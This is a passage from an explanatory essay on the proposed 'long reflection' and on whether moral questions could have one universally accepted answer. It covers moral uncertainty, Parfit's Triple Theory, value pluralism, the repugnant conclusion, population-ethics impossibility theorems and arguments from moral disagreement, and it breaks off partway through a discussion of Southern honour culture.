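# Universal moral theory and the long reflection: whether moral questions could be settled, and whether people could be obliged to accept the answer

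## The proposal for a long reflection and the questions it raises

The long reflection is a proposed period in humanity's future during which people would put off irreversible choices, such as how to settle other star systems, until they had worked out what is valuable. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, publicized the idea between 2018 and 2020. Both had helped found effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to do as much good as they can. The proposal reflects an old hope of moral philosophy, that enough careful thought would show how everyone ought to live. It does not say what would happen to people who heard the result and did not believe it.

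MacAskill starts from the grave moral errors of serious thinkers. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) introduces an interview with him using the example of Immanuel Kant, who thought that women had no place in civil society and that some races had more moral worth than others. MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that people today are making mistakes on the same scale. His own example, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), is Aristotle, who was ahead of his time on many issues but still defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good things in life without it. Later generations can undo such a mistake on one planet, but they might not be able to once settlers had carried it to thousands. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay defending the idea of a long reflection, gives the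 example that if people had gone to the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them.

Other mistakes would be harder to recognise. A moral theory is a general account of what people ought to do and why. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Crisp (2020), in *Are We climbing the same mountain*, follows the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in seeing the main debate as one between egoists (each person should pursue his or her own good), consequentialists (people should bring about the best results) and deontologists (some acts are wrong even when the results are good). Even theories that look similar can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a billion people each have a life with a welfare score of 1. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, so these people add a billion to the value of the world. A critical-level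 view counts how far each life lies above or below a threshold, so if the threshold is 1.5, the same people make the world worse by half a billion. *For A Deep Reflection* uses this pair of theories to show that one side's utopia can be the other side's nightmare. The two sides could agree on every fact about such lives and still disagree about whether a civilisation that filled a galaxy with them had done something splendid or terrible.

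Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that a beer is poisoned is uncertain about a fact. Someone who knows that killing one person would save five, but cannot decide whether the killing would be right, is morally uncertain. MacAskill told Wiblin that people should handle the second case much as they handle the first, by multiplying how good or bad the act is on each view by the probability of that view and adding the results. Suppose she gives consequentialism a probability of 0.6 and a rival view 0.4. On consequentialism the killing saves four lives on balance, which contributes 2.4. If the rival view makes the killing as bad as the loss of five lives, it contributes −2 and the total favours killing. If it makes the killing as bad as the loss of ten, it contributes −4 and the total counts against killing.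 Neither theory specifies how to compare its values with the other's, and MacAskill admits that this is a serious unsolved problem. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, covers the subject at book length. MacAskill also draws a simpler lesson, that people should study moral questions further and keep options open in the meantime, and a long reflection would do both on the scale of a civilisation.

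### Ord's three stages

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, Ord proposed a strategy in three stages: reach existential security, hold the long reflection, then achieve humanity's potential.

Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A pandemic that killed everyone would be the plainest case, but Ord also includes a collapse of civilisation from which nobody could recover, and a permanent dystopia. All three involve lock-in, an event after which nobody can change some feature of the future. Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, imagines a global tyranny that lasts twenty years, uses that time to put surveillance into every room of every house, and so survives for another hundred, by which time it has even better tools. Lock-in need not be bad, and Ord intends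 the reflection itself to end in one. Humanity would commit itself to some vision of its future, but only after centuries of thought, so that the commitment was a considered one.

Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a summary of this part of the book, reproduces Ord's arithmetic to show why staying low matters. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, and its chance of surviving a thousand centuries would be about one in 23,000. If the risk instead started at 1 percent and shrank by a tenth each century, the risks would add up to only 10 percent however long the series ran, and the chance of surviving all of it would be a little over 90 percent. The summary adds a case that Ord's example leaves out, in which the risk never falls but is tiny from the start.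 A risk of one in 100 trillion per year comes to about 1 percent over a trillion years. Existential security therefore allows some danger in any given century, as long as the total risk over the whole future is low.

Humanity would then have time to think. Ord described some of the questions it might consider in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. One is how people should govern a growing number of planets. Another is whether, if people could alter their bodies and minds, all humans should keep certain qualities in common or change in different directions over millions of years. In the third stage, humanity would act on the answers.

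Critics have attacked the order of the stages. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that making the world safe would already mean making some of the decisions that the reflection was supposed to prepare. Hanson (2021) rejects the proposal outright in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), doubts that reflection would be a distinct phase at all.

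### How long, and with whom

MacAskill used the name "long reflection" before Ord's book appeared. In the interview of January 2018, he pictured a world with almost no risk of extinction, far greater intelligence and knowledge than today's, and perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. He also added an argument about coordination to the one from moral uncertainty. He told Wiblin that people disagree about what civilisation is for, and that it would help to have a goal they could all support, whatever their values. Finding out what is valuable might be that goal, because people who share no conclusions could still agree to hold the inquiry.

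By September 2018, MacAskill was speaking of a long reflection of perhaps a million years, in a podcast interview with Lucas Perry that MichaelA quotes at length. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) suggests "perhaps tens of thousands of years" and treats it as an open question whether humanity is ever likely to be in a situation that warrants such a pause. Ord's figure is "centuries (or more)". The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* lists these figures alongside one from the writer Wei Dai, thousands or millions of years. The longest of these periods is some thousands of times the shortest.

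The longer figures come from comparing the delay with the length of the future. Ten thousand years out of a billion is like seven hours in a life of eighty years. A million years out of the hundred trillion that MacAskill allows before the stars burn out is like 25 seconds. These comparisons show that the delay would be proportionally small if the future is that long, but not how much thinking the questions need, which might be far less or endless. Ord acknowledges that his own figure is a guess, and according to *For A Deep Reflection* he never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal. That essay drops the long timescale because AI systems might do more moral inquiry in a few years than people could in a thousand.

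In the podcast extracts in MichaelA, MacAskill says he is sympathetic to the idea of moral truth but that it would still be reckless to tell highly capable AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it. He would have the systems produce arguments and let people judge them, at least for a very long time.

It is less clear who would take part in the reflection. MacAskill's 10 billion debaters seem to include everyone. Ord told Fitch that many people would have other projects, and that the reflection would be a public conversation they could join if they wished. Ord also compares the reflection to the Renaissance, and *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the idea, points out that most people alive at that time had no part in it. The blogger worries that those who do the reflecting may come to think that anyone who disagrees has not reflected enough.

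This difference seems to matter more than the difference in length. If everyone takes part, everyone who has to live with the answer has at least had the chance to follow the reasoning. In Ord's version, most people might simply be told what others had concluded.

### The results that Ord allows for

What the inquiry could find depends partly on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Moral theorists ask whether slavery was wrong in Aristotle's Athens, while metaethicists ask what it would mean for Aristotle to have been mistaken about it.

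Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, Aristotle was mistaken about slavery much as he was mistaken in thinking that the sun goes round the earth, and he would have been just as mistaken if every Greek, slaves included, had agreed with him. Moral anti-realists deny that there are truths of that kind. An anti-realist can loathe slavery as much as anyone. She may think, for instance, that in calling it wrong she expresses her opposition to it and does not report a fact. Subjectivism is a form of anti-realism on which moral claims can be true, but true because of people's attitudes. On a simple version, anyone who disapproves of slavery speaks truly in calling it wrong, and Aristotle, who approved, spoke truly in calling it just. (More careful versions appeal to what he would have thought with better information and no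 errors of reasoning, which may rescue the verdict against him.)

Ord worded his aim so that people in any of these camps could share it. The passage runs across pages 191 and 192 of *The Precipice*, and *Reading List Preview* copies it out. The reflection should reach a final answer about the best kind of future for humanity, and Ord allows for three results, in descending order of ambition:

- the true answer, "if truth is applicable to moral questions";
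- failing that, the answer "we would converge to under an ideal process of reflection";
- if reason cannot resolve every dispute or uncertainty, the future that gives "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives".

The phrase "would converge" is conditional. It concerns what people would think after ideal reflection, and actual people, who reflect less than ideally, might never reach agreement. The answer Ord wants is also narrower than a moral theory, since it concerns the best future for humanity and need not cover questions such as whether to lie to a friend. A utilitarian and a deontologist could in principle give the same answer for different reasons, so humanity might settle Ord's question without settling which moral theory is correct. Conciliation requires even less agreement, and Ord's note suggests that people with rival worldviews might divide the galaxies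 between them. Ord also writes both of what "we truly desire" and of the best realisation of humanity's potential. A subjectivist will readily accept the talk of desire, but a realist will want to add that people can truly desire something worthless.

*For A Deep Reflection* argues that the proposal does not need realism. One can believe that a person who wants a beautiful universe should think carefully about how to make one without believing that beauty is objective. Careful thought can indeed help people act better by their own standards, but that does not mean that people who start from different standards will end up with the same ones. A single final answer for humanity would require either that convergence or a compromise.

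### From a true theory to an accepted one

Several separate questions, which are easy to overlook, have to be answered before we can move from the claim that morality has a right answer to the claim that everyone should be persuaded to accept it.

Moral realism alone does not guarantee that there is one correct theory, since there could be moral truths that no single set of principles captures. Even if there is one, people might be unable to find it. Some definite number of leaves fell in Athens on the day Aristotle died, and nobody will ever know what it was. MacAskill told Wiblin that moral inquiry has a special handicap because moral truths, if there are any, hold independently of experience, so events give no feedback to people who get them wrong. A society can live by a false morality for centuries and prosper, with nothing like the collapse of a bridge built on false mechanics to reveal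 the error.

A philosopher could discover the correct moral theory and persuade nobody, and whole civilisations have accepted slavery, so agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. MacAskill still treats agreement as evidence. In the podcast extracts in MichaelA, he hopes that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct view if there is one, and says that he would grow more suspicious of the whole idea if they did not. This inference assumes that their reflection leads them towards the truth, but people who spend ten thousand years together could come to agree for other reasons.

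Suppose the theory is true, its discoverers know it is true, and most people accept it, but one woman has read the arguments and finds them weak. Is she obliged to accept the theory? She may well be obliged to act as it requires, for instance by giving to people in need, but that doesn't oblige her to believe the theory that explains why she should give. If she believes it on the word of people who spent their lives reflecting, she will hold the right view without understanding the reasons for it, and it is not obvious that anyone wanted her to accept it in that way.

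Even if a person ought to accept the answer to a moral question, it is a separate question whether others may force her to. People ought to be grateful to those who have helped them, but hardly anyone thinks the state should fine the ungrateful. There is also the question of whether people may be forced to act in certain ways, whatever they believe, and this arises even if no moral theory ever gains general acceptance. Ord suggested to Fitch that humanity might choose a diversity of civilisations over a unified future, and then wondered whether those civilisations would need some kind of constitution to stop them destroying each other. Such a constitution would bind settlers who had never accepted the moral reasoning behind it.

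## What a universal moral theory would be and why one is hard to construct

A moral theory could be universal in three senses. It might apply to everyone, wherever they live and whatever they believe. Its verdicts might all follow from one set of principles. Or everyone might accept it. A theory can have one of these features without the others.

The Romans believed that the priest of Jupiter must not ride a horse or touch a corpse. If the whole world had adopted Roman religion, everyone would have accepted these rules, although they bound only one man and no obvious principle connected them. Utilitarianism, if true, applies to everyone, and all its verdicts follow from one principle, but many people who understand it well reject it. A code can also rest on a single principle but apply to only some people. An order of knights might derive all its rules from loyalty to its lord and think that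 none of them applied to peasants.

Philosophers usually want a theory with the first two features together, which means one set of moral principles that is correct for everyone. Such a theory could still require different things of different people. For example, a principle that parents must feed their children currently requires nothing of people without children, but it applies to them too, because it would bind them if they had a child.

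Many philosophers who doubt that there is a universal moral theory would still say that gratuitous cruelty is wrong for anyone, anywhere. They doubt that this judgment and all other correct moral judgments could follow from one set of principles.

### Parfit's Triple Theory

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the most ambitious recent attempt to unify moral theories in *On What Matters* (first two volumes, 2011). He argued that the best versions of three rival traditions condemn the same acts, and he compared their followers to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) wrote that different moral theories might all be true but conflicting ones could not, and that it would be a tragedy if there was no "single true morality".

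Parfit took a test for principles from each tradition. Kant held that people should act only on maxims, or personal policies, that they could will to be universal laws. Parfit thought this test failed as Kant stated it. A man whose one policy is to do whatever is best for himself might save a drowning child because he hopes for a reward. The policy is bad, but he does nothing wrong in saving the child. Parfit therefore dropped the appeal to policies. He also replaced what each person could will with what all people could will. On the revised test, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.

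The contractualist test comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Parfit called these rules optimific.

The Triple Theory combines the three tests. According to the formula quoted in Philosophy Now's *On What Matters by Derek Parfit*, an act is wrong exactly when it breaks some principle that is "optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable". The tests concern what people have reason to choose. Parfit also hoped that people would agree under ideal conditions, but a principle could pass the tests even if nobody had ever heard of it.

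Most of the work goes into showing that the tests select the same principles. McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, lay out the route from the Kantian test to rule consequentialism, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. People can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
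3. Everyone's impartial reasons favour the optimific principles most strongly.
4. Nobody has other reasons that decisively outweigh these impartial ones.
5. There is no other set of principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
6. So everyone ought to follow the optimific principles.

Step 4 looks doubtful. Under the best rules for the world, a woman might lose her house, or her son might die, so she surely has reason to prefer different rules. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*, explains Parfit's answer. The woman is choosing for everyone, everywhere and for all time, so the effects on strangers are immense, and her concern for herself and her family does not outweigh them. She also cannot object that the rules are morally wrong, because the argument is meant to establish what is wrong. Parfit needs to claim only that she would not be irrational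 to choose the best rules. Rules that favoured her would then fail at step 5 if strangers lacked sufficient reason to choose them.

Scanlon's test needed larger changes. It lets people object to a principle only on behalf of single individuals, so the number of people on each side does not count. Parfit imagines doctors who can give one person twenty more years of life or give five more years to each of a thousand others. None of the thousand stands to lose as much as the one. Parfit argues that the thousand could still reasonably reject a principle that favoured the one, because together they would lose 5,000 years. Parfit also wanted Scanlon to allow some objections that no particular person could make. A bad energy policy might lower the quality of life centuries from now and also change which people exist, so nobody alive then could complain that it had made them worse off.

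The main objection to the Triple Theory is that Parfit makes the three theories agree only by changing them, and the versions their supporters hold still disagree. Scanlon's own version does not allow the thousand patients' losses to be added together. Kantians and rule consequentialists also disagree about killing. For Kant, killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would prevent more killings, and this holds in any world that contains moral agents. A rule consequentialist has to consider how hard it would be to get people to accept a rule against it. McNaughton and Rawling imagine a people so bloodthirsty that getting them to give up gladiatorial contests would take enormous effort. The best rules for such a people might allow the contests, in which case rule consequentialism would imply that the killings are not wrong.

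Hooker is friendlier to the project, but he makes an observation that weakens it as evidence. Parfit relied on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. Hooker finds it unsurprising that theories have similar implications if philosophers in every tradition adjust them to match the same intuitions about lying and killing. Such agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between theories developed independently.

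The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* compares Parfit's argument with an earlier one by Sidgwick, who tried to show that his opponents' own principles led to utilitarianism. Parfit's argument depends on premises about reasons and value that Kantians may reject. On the reviewer's account, Parfit has found a principle that Kantians do not necessarily hold, preferred it to theirs by standards they do not share, and matched it to rule consequentialism on assumptions they deny. That may be an important result, but it hardly shows that Kantians and consequentialists never deeply disagreed.

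Parfit compared his revisions of Kant to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew. This comparison will persuade only those who agree about which parts of Kant's theory can be discarded, and a Kantian may think that an absolute ban on killing the innocent should have been kept. Parfit also said that people had strong reasons to accept the Triple Theory, not that they ought to, and that they could justifiably reject it if it conflicted too often with their intuitions.

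Hooker would add a fourth member, common-sense morality, which combines a general duty to do good, prohibitions on harming, stealing, lying and breaking promises, special obligations to family and friends, and some freedom to favour oneself. He thinks it contains the same duties and permissions as the best versions of the other three, but without any claim about whether a deeper principle justifies them. That raises the question of why anyone should expect to find one.

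### Ross, Berlin and Dancy

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross thought that no deeper principle underlies our various moral duties. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed seven kinds of duty: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning kindnesses, distributing benefits fairly, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. Each duty always counts, but any of them can be outweighed. Ross imagines that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. A simple consequentialist would have to break the promise, which Ross thought clearly mistaken. But he would have broken a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if he could help the victims of an accident instead. On his view there is no formula for how much extra good justifies breaking a promise, so people have to judge each case.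 Ross's duties apply to everyone, but the list alone doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict.

A monist, who believes that one basic principle underlies all the duties, might try to put promises on the same scale as everything else. If breaking a promise is in itself bad by, say, 50 units, then breaking it produces only 951 units, and keeping it is better. Hooker describes a theory of this kind that Parfit developed in the third volume of *On What Matters*. But the only basis for the figure of 50 is the intuition it is meant to explain. If the monist then adds separate figures for ingratitude and unfairness, her theory becomes Ross's list of duties with numbers attached.

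Rule consequentialism gives the monist a better reply. People who can rely on each other's promises can make plans together, so a rule of keeping promises except in emergencies would probably do more good than a rule of keeping them only when no better option comes up. This covers both of Ross's cases and explains why promises matter. McNaughton and Rawling, whose own view is close to Ross's, think such explanations are often wrong. On Hooker's version of rule consequentialism, the best rules let people favour their friends because stamping out the tendency would be too burdensome, and McNaughton and Rawling doubt that the case for friendship rests on that. They see no reason why benevolence, fairness and respect for people's choices should have a common root, and they suspect that the search for one is "a philosopher's fantasy". The monist can at least reply that a common root may still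 be found, just as physicists had separate laws for electricity and magnetism until Maxwell joined them.

Ross assumed that every conflict has a right answer, even if no formula gives it. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, explores a pluralism in which some conflicts have none. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill twenty people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a football player off a bridge into its path. Many people think the bystander must divert the trolley but must not push the football player, yet four decades of argument have not produced a generally accepted moral difference between the cases. Killoren suggests that there may be no such difference. In both cases, the bystander would have absolute obligations to save the twenty and not to kill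 the one, so she would do wrong whatever she did. A monist will take the contradiction as a sign that one of the two principles is false. Killoren claims only a reasonable chance that such dilemmas exist, but if they do, people could know the whole truth about morality and still have no advice for the bystander.

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin was concerned more with conflicts between values than between duties. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that people pursue many genuine values, that these can be incompatible, and that there is no common measure for trading one against another. He thought liberty and equality were both really valuable, so he was not a relativist. He also thought a government that gives up some of one for the other loses something even when it chooses well. He was attacking the old belief that all good things must fit together in a single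 perfect arrangement, which he thought had helped to justify a great deal of slaughter. If Berlin was right, Ord's question about the best kind of future for humanity might have no single answer, even for people who had made no mistakes.

A monist can reply to Berlin that people compare such values all the time. Hardly anyone would let a thousand people die to spare one traveller a minute at a checkpoint, so liberty and safety must be at least partly comparable. Harder comparisons may be imprecise, as Parfit thought many comparisons of value were. Suppose that neither the career of a great novelist nor that of a great surgeon is better than the other. If they were exactly equal, adding one good year to the surgeon's career would make it the better one, but most people would still hesitate to say that it was. Parfit would call the two careers imprecisely equal. A single theory can rank some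 options and leave others imprecisely equal, so conflicts of value don't seem to rule one out. But such a theory would offer less than people wanted, because it probably couldn't rank two whole civilisations, one freer and the other more equal.

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, objects even to Ross's list. Ross thought that a promise always gives some reason to keep it. Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on principles. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Someone who borrows a book normally has a reason to return it to the lender. If she discovers that the lender stole it from a library, Dancy thinks she has no reason at all to return it to him.

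The monist can respond with a better principle, perhaps that people should return borrowed things to whoever has a right to them. Dancy can then look for an exception (Plato had already thought of a friend who lends a weapon, goes mad and wants it back), and the monist can repair the principle again. Nobody seems to have shown that the repairs must end or that they cannot. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith offered the monist a different argument, based on how children learn the word "wrong". Children hear adults call a limited number of acts wrong, then apply the word correctly to new ones. It would be hard to see how they managed this if wrong acts had no pattern in common. But the pattern might still be too complicated for anyone to write down, in which case there would be a universal theory that no reflection could state.

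### The mere addition paradox

Ross, Berlin and Dancy doubt that principles can capture people's moral judgements. In population ethics, the judgements themselves seem to contradict each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the main problem in this field is to find an adequate theory of the value of outcomes that differ in how many people there are, who they are and how well they live. Totalism and the critical-level view are two attempts at such a theory. Parfit showed how hard the problem is with the mere addition paradox, which compares three populations. In the version below, a life with welfare above 0 is worth living.

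| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1,000 people at 101, and 1,000 more at 20 | 121,000 | 60.5 |
| B | 2,000 people at 70 | 140,000 | 70 |

A+ seems better than A. Each of the original thousand people gains a little, and a thousand other people get lives worth living. (Parfit's version left the original people's welfare unchanged, but the extra unit here makes it harder to deny that A+ is better.) The added people are worse off than the rest, but nobody has taken anything from them, and in A they would not have existed.

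B seems better than A+. Each of the better-off people loses 31, but each of the worse-off people gains 50, so the total and the average both rise and the inequality disappears. If B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then B is better than A.

So far this is not very alarming, since 2,000 people at 70 might well be better than 1,000 at 100. But we can repeat the same two steps starting from B. Each round doubles the population and multiplies welfare per person by 0.7. After ten rounds there are 1,024,000 people at about 2.8, and after twenty there are more than a billion at about 0.08. By the same reasoning, this last population is better than A. Parfit called the general result the repugnant conclusion: however many billions of people have wonderful lives, some far larger population whose lives were barely worth living would be better, other things being equal.

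*Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* explains that this problem arises for every moral theory, utilitarian or not, on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal, and that a theory on which welfare did not matter even then would be very strange.

To avoid the conclusion, one has to reject some part of the argument. An averagist, who judges populations by their average welfare, rejects the move from A to A+ because the average falls from 100 to 60.5. So does someone with a critical level of 30, for whom the newcomers count as a loss of 10,000 and the gain to the original people is only 1,000. Both views have the nasty consequence that adding one person in agony can be better than adding many people with positive welfare. Suppose one could add to A either one person at −100 or a thousand people at 20, with no effect on anyone else. The average would be about 99.8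 with the one person and 60 with the thousand. On the critical-level view, the one person subtracts 130 and the thousand subtract 10,000.

Someone who rejects the move from A+ to B has to prefer a smaller total, a smaller average and more inequality. To link these steps, the argument assumes that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. The American philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned this assumption. If it is false, there might be no best outcome among several, because each would be worse than another.

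A less drastic way out is to say that some comparisons between populations are imprecise. Parfit pointed out that "not worse than", unlike "at least as good as", is not transitive: C may be not worse than B, and B not worse than A, although C is worse than A. So if each population in the series were merely not worse than the one before, the last could still be worse than A. But in the version above each step looks like an improvement, so anyone who takes this way out has to explain why at least one step is not.

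### The impossibility theorems

Perhaps nobody has yet thought of the right theory. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems which show that no theory of population ethics, including those that nobody has invented yet, can satisfy certain short lists of plausible conditions. The earlier theorems in this field all included a condition that ruled out the repugnant conclusion, as he notes in *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (2009), so anyone prepared to accept that conclusion could shrug them off. Arrhenius later replaced this condition with a weaker one. Loosely put, his conditions are then:

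- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, the first is better.
- A slight loss to one well-off person does not make things worse overall if enough worse-off people rise to her new level.
- A slight loss to one person, however badly off, does not make things worse overall if enough other people go from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.
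- There is some number of wretched lives that it is never better to add than people whose lives are worth living.
- There is some number of excellent lives that it is at least as good to add as a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Averagism and the critical-level view violate the condition about wretched lives, as the example of the person in agony shows. Totalism violates the last condition. A million people at 100 have a total welfare of 100 million. A million tormented people at −100 and 300 million people at 1 have a total of 200 million, so a totalist has to prefer the second group. A totalist who accepts the repugnant conclusion therefore has to accept this one as well.

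### What 29 authors agreed on

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement in *Utilitas* by 29 authors, most of them philosophers and economists, including MacAskill and Ord. They agree that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that its other features matter and may prove decisive. They also agree that the plausibility of many principles that lead to the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent, but they leave open whether there are other reasons for moral scepticism. They do not jointly accept or reject the repugnant conclusion, or endorse any theory.

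Their reasons differ, and some reject arguments that others rely on. Some distrust the intuition that the conclusion is repugnant, because people have no feel for very large numbers, may picture themselves among the well-off few, and may imagine a life barely worth living as a bad life when it is by definition a good one. Others take the impossibility theorems as evidence that the conclusion is true. Others think the conclusion is not well defined, because "a life worth living" may have no clear meaning outside a particular context. Some also note that the conclusion requires populations of unlimited size, so theories that disagree about it might agree about every choice people will really face. This is more reassuring for near-term population policy than for plans to settle a galaxy, where populations could be far larger.

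The statement's signatories agreed, for different reasons, that one famous objection is not enough to refute a theory. The statement is not a survey, so it does not show how common these views are among other specialists.

Zuber and colleagues also report that Parfit, late in his career, called some of his earlier reasoning about the repugnant conclusion a mistake. He had come to think that nobody can justifiably reject a strong argument merely because its conclusion is implausible. That seems right, but the premises of these arguments rest on intuition too. People accept the move from A to A+ because A+ seems better to them, and it is not obvious why that intuition should count for more than their horror at the repugnant conclusion.

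### Does some intuition have to go, or every theory?

The theorems appear to show that people's considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, which means, as *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* puts it, that at least one of them is false. A moral theory could still be true, but it would violate one of the theorems' conditions, and people would have been wrong to find that condition compelling. The theorems rule out every theory only if a true theory must fit all of people's considered beliefs, and nobody demands that in other subjects. Mathematicians, for example, once found it natural to suppose that every property defines a set of the things that have it. After Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from this in 1901, they gave up the supposition and kept set theory.

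Mathematicians could try out replacement axioms and see which ones gave them the mathematics they needed, and most of them settled on the same few. The theorems in population ethics show that at least one condition must be given up but not which one, and there is no agreed test of this kind for deciding.

Moral realists think there is still a fact about which belief is false, even if nobody can discover it. Subjectivists have more reason to worry, because there may be several equally good ways to make people's inconsistent attitudes consistent. After long and careful thought, one person might accept the repugnant conclusion, while another might decide that A+ is not better than A. On a subjectivist view, it is possible that neither has made a mistake.

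## Whether moral disagreement shows that there is nothing to discover

The impossibility theorems concern conflicts among beliefs that one person may hold. People have also disagreed with each other about morality for as long as anyone has written about it. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that what one person thinks is good, another thinks is bad, and he concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. If he was right, people who spent ten thousand years looking for moral truth would be looking for something that does not exist.

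An argument from moral disagreement to the absence of moral truth needs a further premise, because people may disagree because one of them is mistaken. Aristotle defended slavery, for example, but there may still be a truth about slavery that he got wrong.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie supplied one in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie was an error theorist. He thought that people who call an act wrong are claiming that it has an objective property, and that no act has any such property, so all these claims are false. Philosophers often set out his argument from relativity like this:

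1. Moral codes differ widely between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. The best explanation is that people's codes reflect their different ways of life, and not that some people have a better view than others of one moral truth.
3. So there is probably no such truth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) discusses Mackie's example of monogamy. Mackie thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He knew that scientists disagree too, but he thought they do so because they speculate from inadequate evidence, and hardly anyone comes to approve of monogamy that way.

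Premise 1 is true, but some of the differences are shallow. Two peoples may treat their dead differently only because they disagree about what happens after death. One society may accept polygamy and another reject it because their circumstances differ, although both would accept the same basic principles. Mackie knew of this reply and thought it had limited force. David Enoch agrees with him here, although Enoch is a moral realist. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008), he doubts that a Nazi would join the human rights movement, or even see that he ought to, once he learned that Jews feel pain and humiliation just as Aryans do.

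Enoch objects more strongly to premise 2. Moral questions are often complicated, people reason badly about them, and many people cannot or will not imagine being in someone else's position. Above all, people stand to gain or lose from the answers. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give almost all their money to famine relief. Even if they are right, it is not surprising that few people believe them, since anyone who did would have to give up most of what they owned or admit to being a terrible person. Enoch points out that it would be much stranger if people's moral views regularly went against their interests, for example if the American South had opposed slavery and the North had defended it. Self-interest also explains what impressed Mackie, because people would rather not discover that the way they live is wrong. And it explains why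 there is more agreement in mathematics, where few people would lose anything if a conjecture turned out to be true.

This explanation works much less well for disputes like the one about the repugnant conclusion. A philosopher gains nothing by being an averagist instead of a totalist, and the people who disagree about such theories have thought about them more than anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists have two other replies. The first is that these disputes concern very general facts, which people may be unable to know even if they can know simpler ones, such as that pain is bad. But the question of what kind of future would be best for humanity is also very general, so a realist who gives this reply has given up on much of what the long reflection was for. The second is that some of the disputed questions have no determinate answer. Enoch is wary of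 relying on this, because if there is no fact about whether abortion is wrong, both sides of that debate are mistaken in thinking that there is, and the realist has to explain two errors instead of one.

Even if premise 2 is true, the conclusion does not follow from it. People might approve of monogamy out of habit, and monogamy might still be the best arrangement. Mackie's explanation does not mention moral truths, but it does not rule them out.

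One way to fill the gap is to add that we should believe in moral truths only if we need them to explain something we observe. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued along these lines. Enoch replies that people need moral truths for another purpose, because they cannot sincerely deliberate about what to do without assuming that there are better and worse answers.

Another way to argue from moral disagreement to there being nothing to discover is to add the premise that people in favourable circumstances would come to agree about any moral truth. A realist could reject this premise and say that the truth is permanently out of reach, but that would be little help to people planning a long reflection, who hope to discover it. They need most moral disagreement to come from ignorance, bias or lack of thought, so that reducing these would reduce the disagreement.

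### The culture of honour

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) argue that some moral disagreement would probably persist even if people agreed on the facts and reasoned well. Their best-known case comes from the social psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attributed the difference to a Southern culture of honour, which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South were descended from herders in places such as Scotland, where a reputation for violent revenge made a herder's cattle less likely to be stolen.

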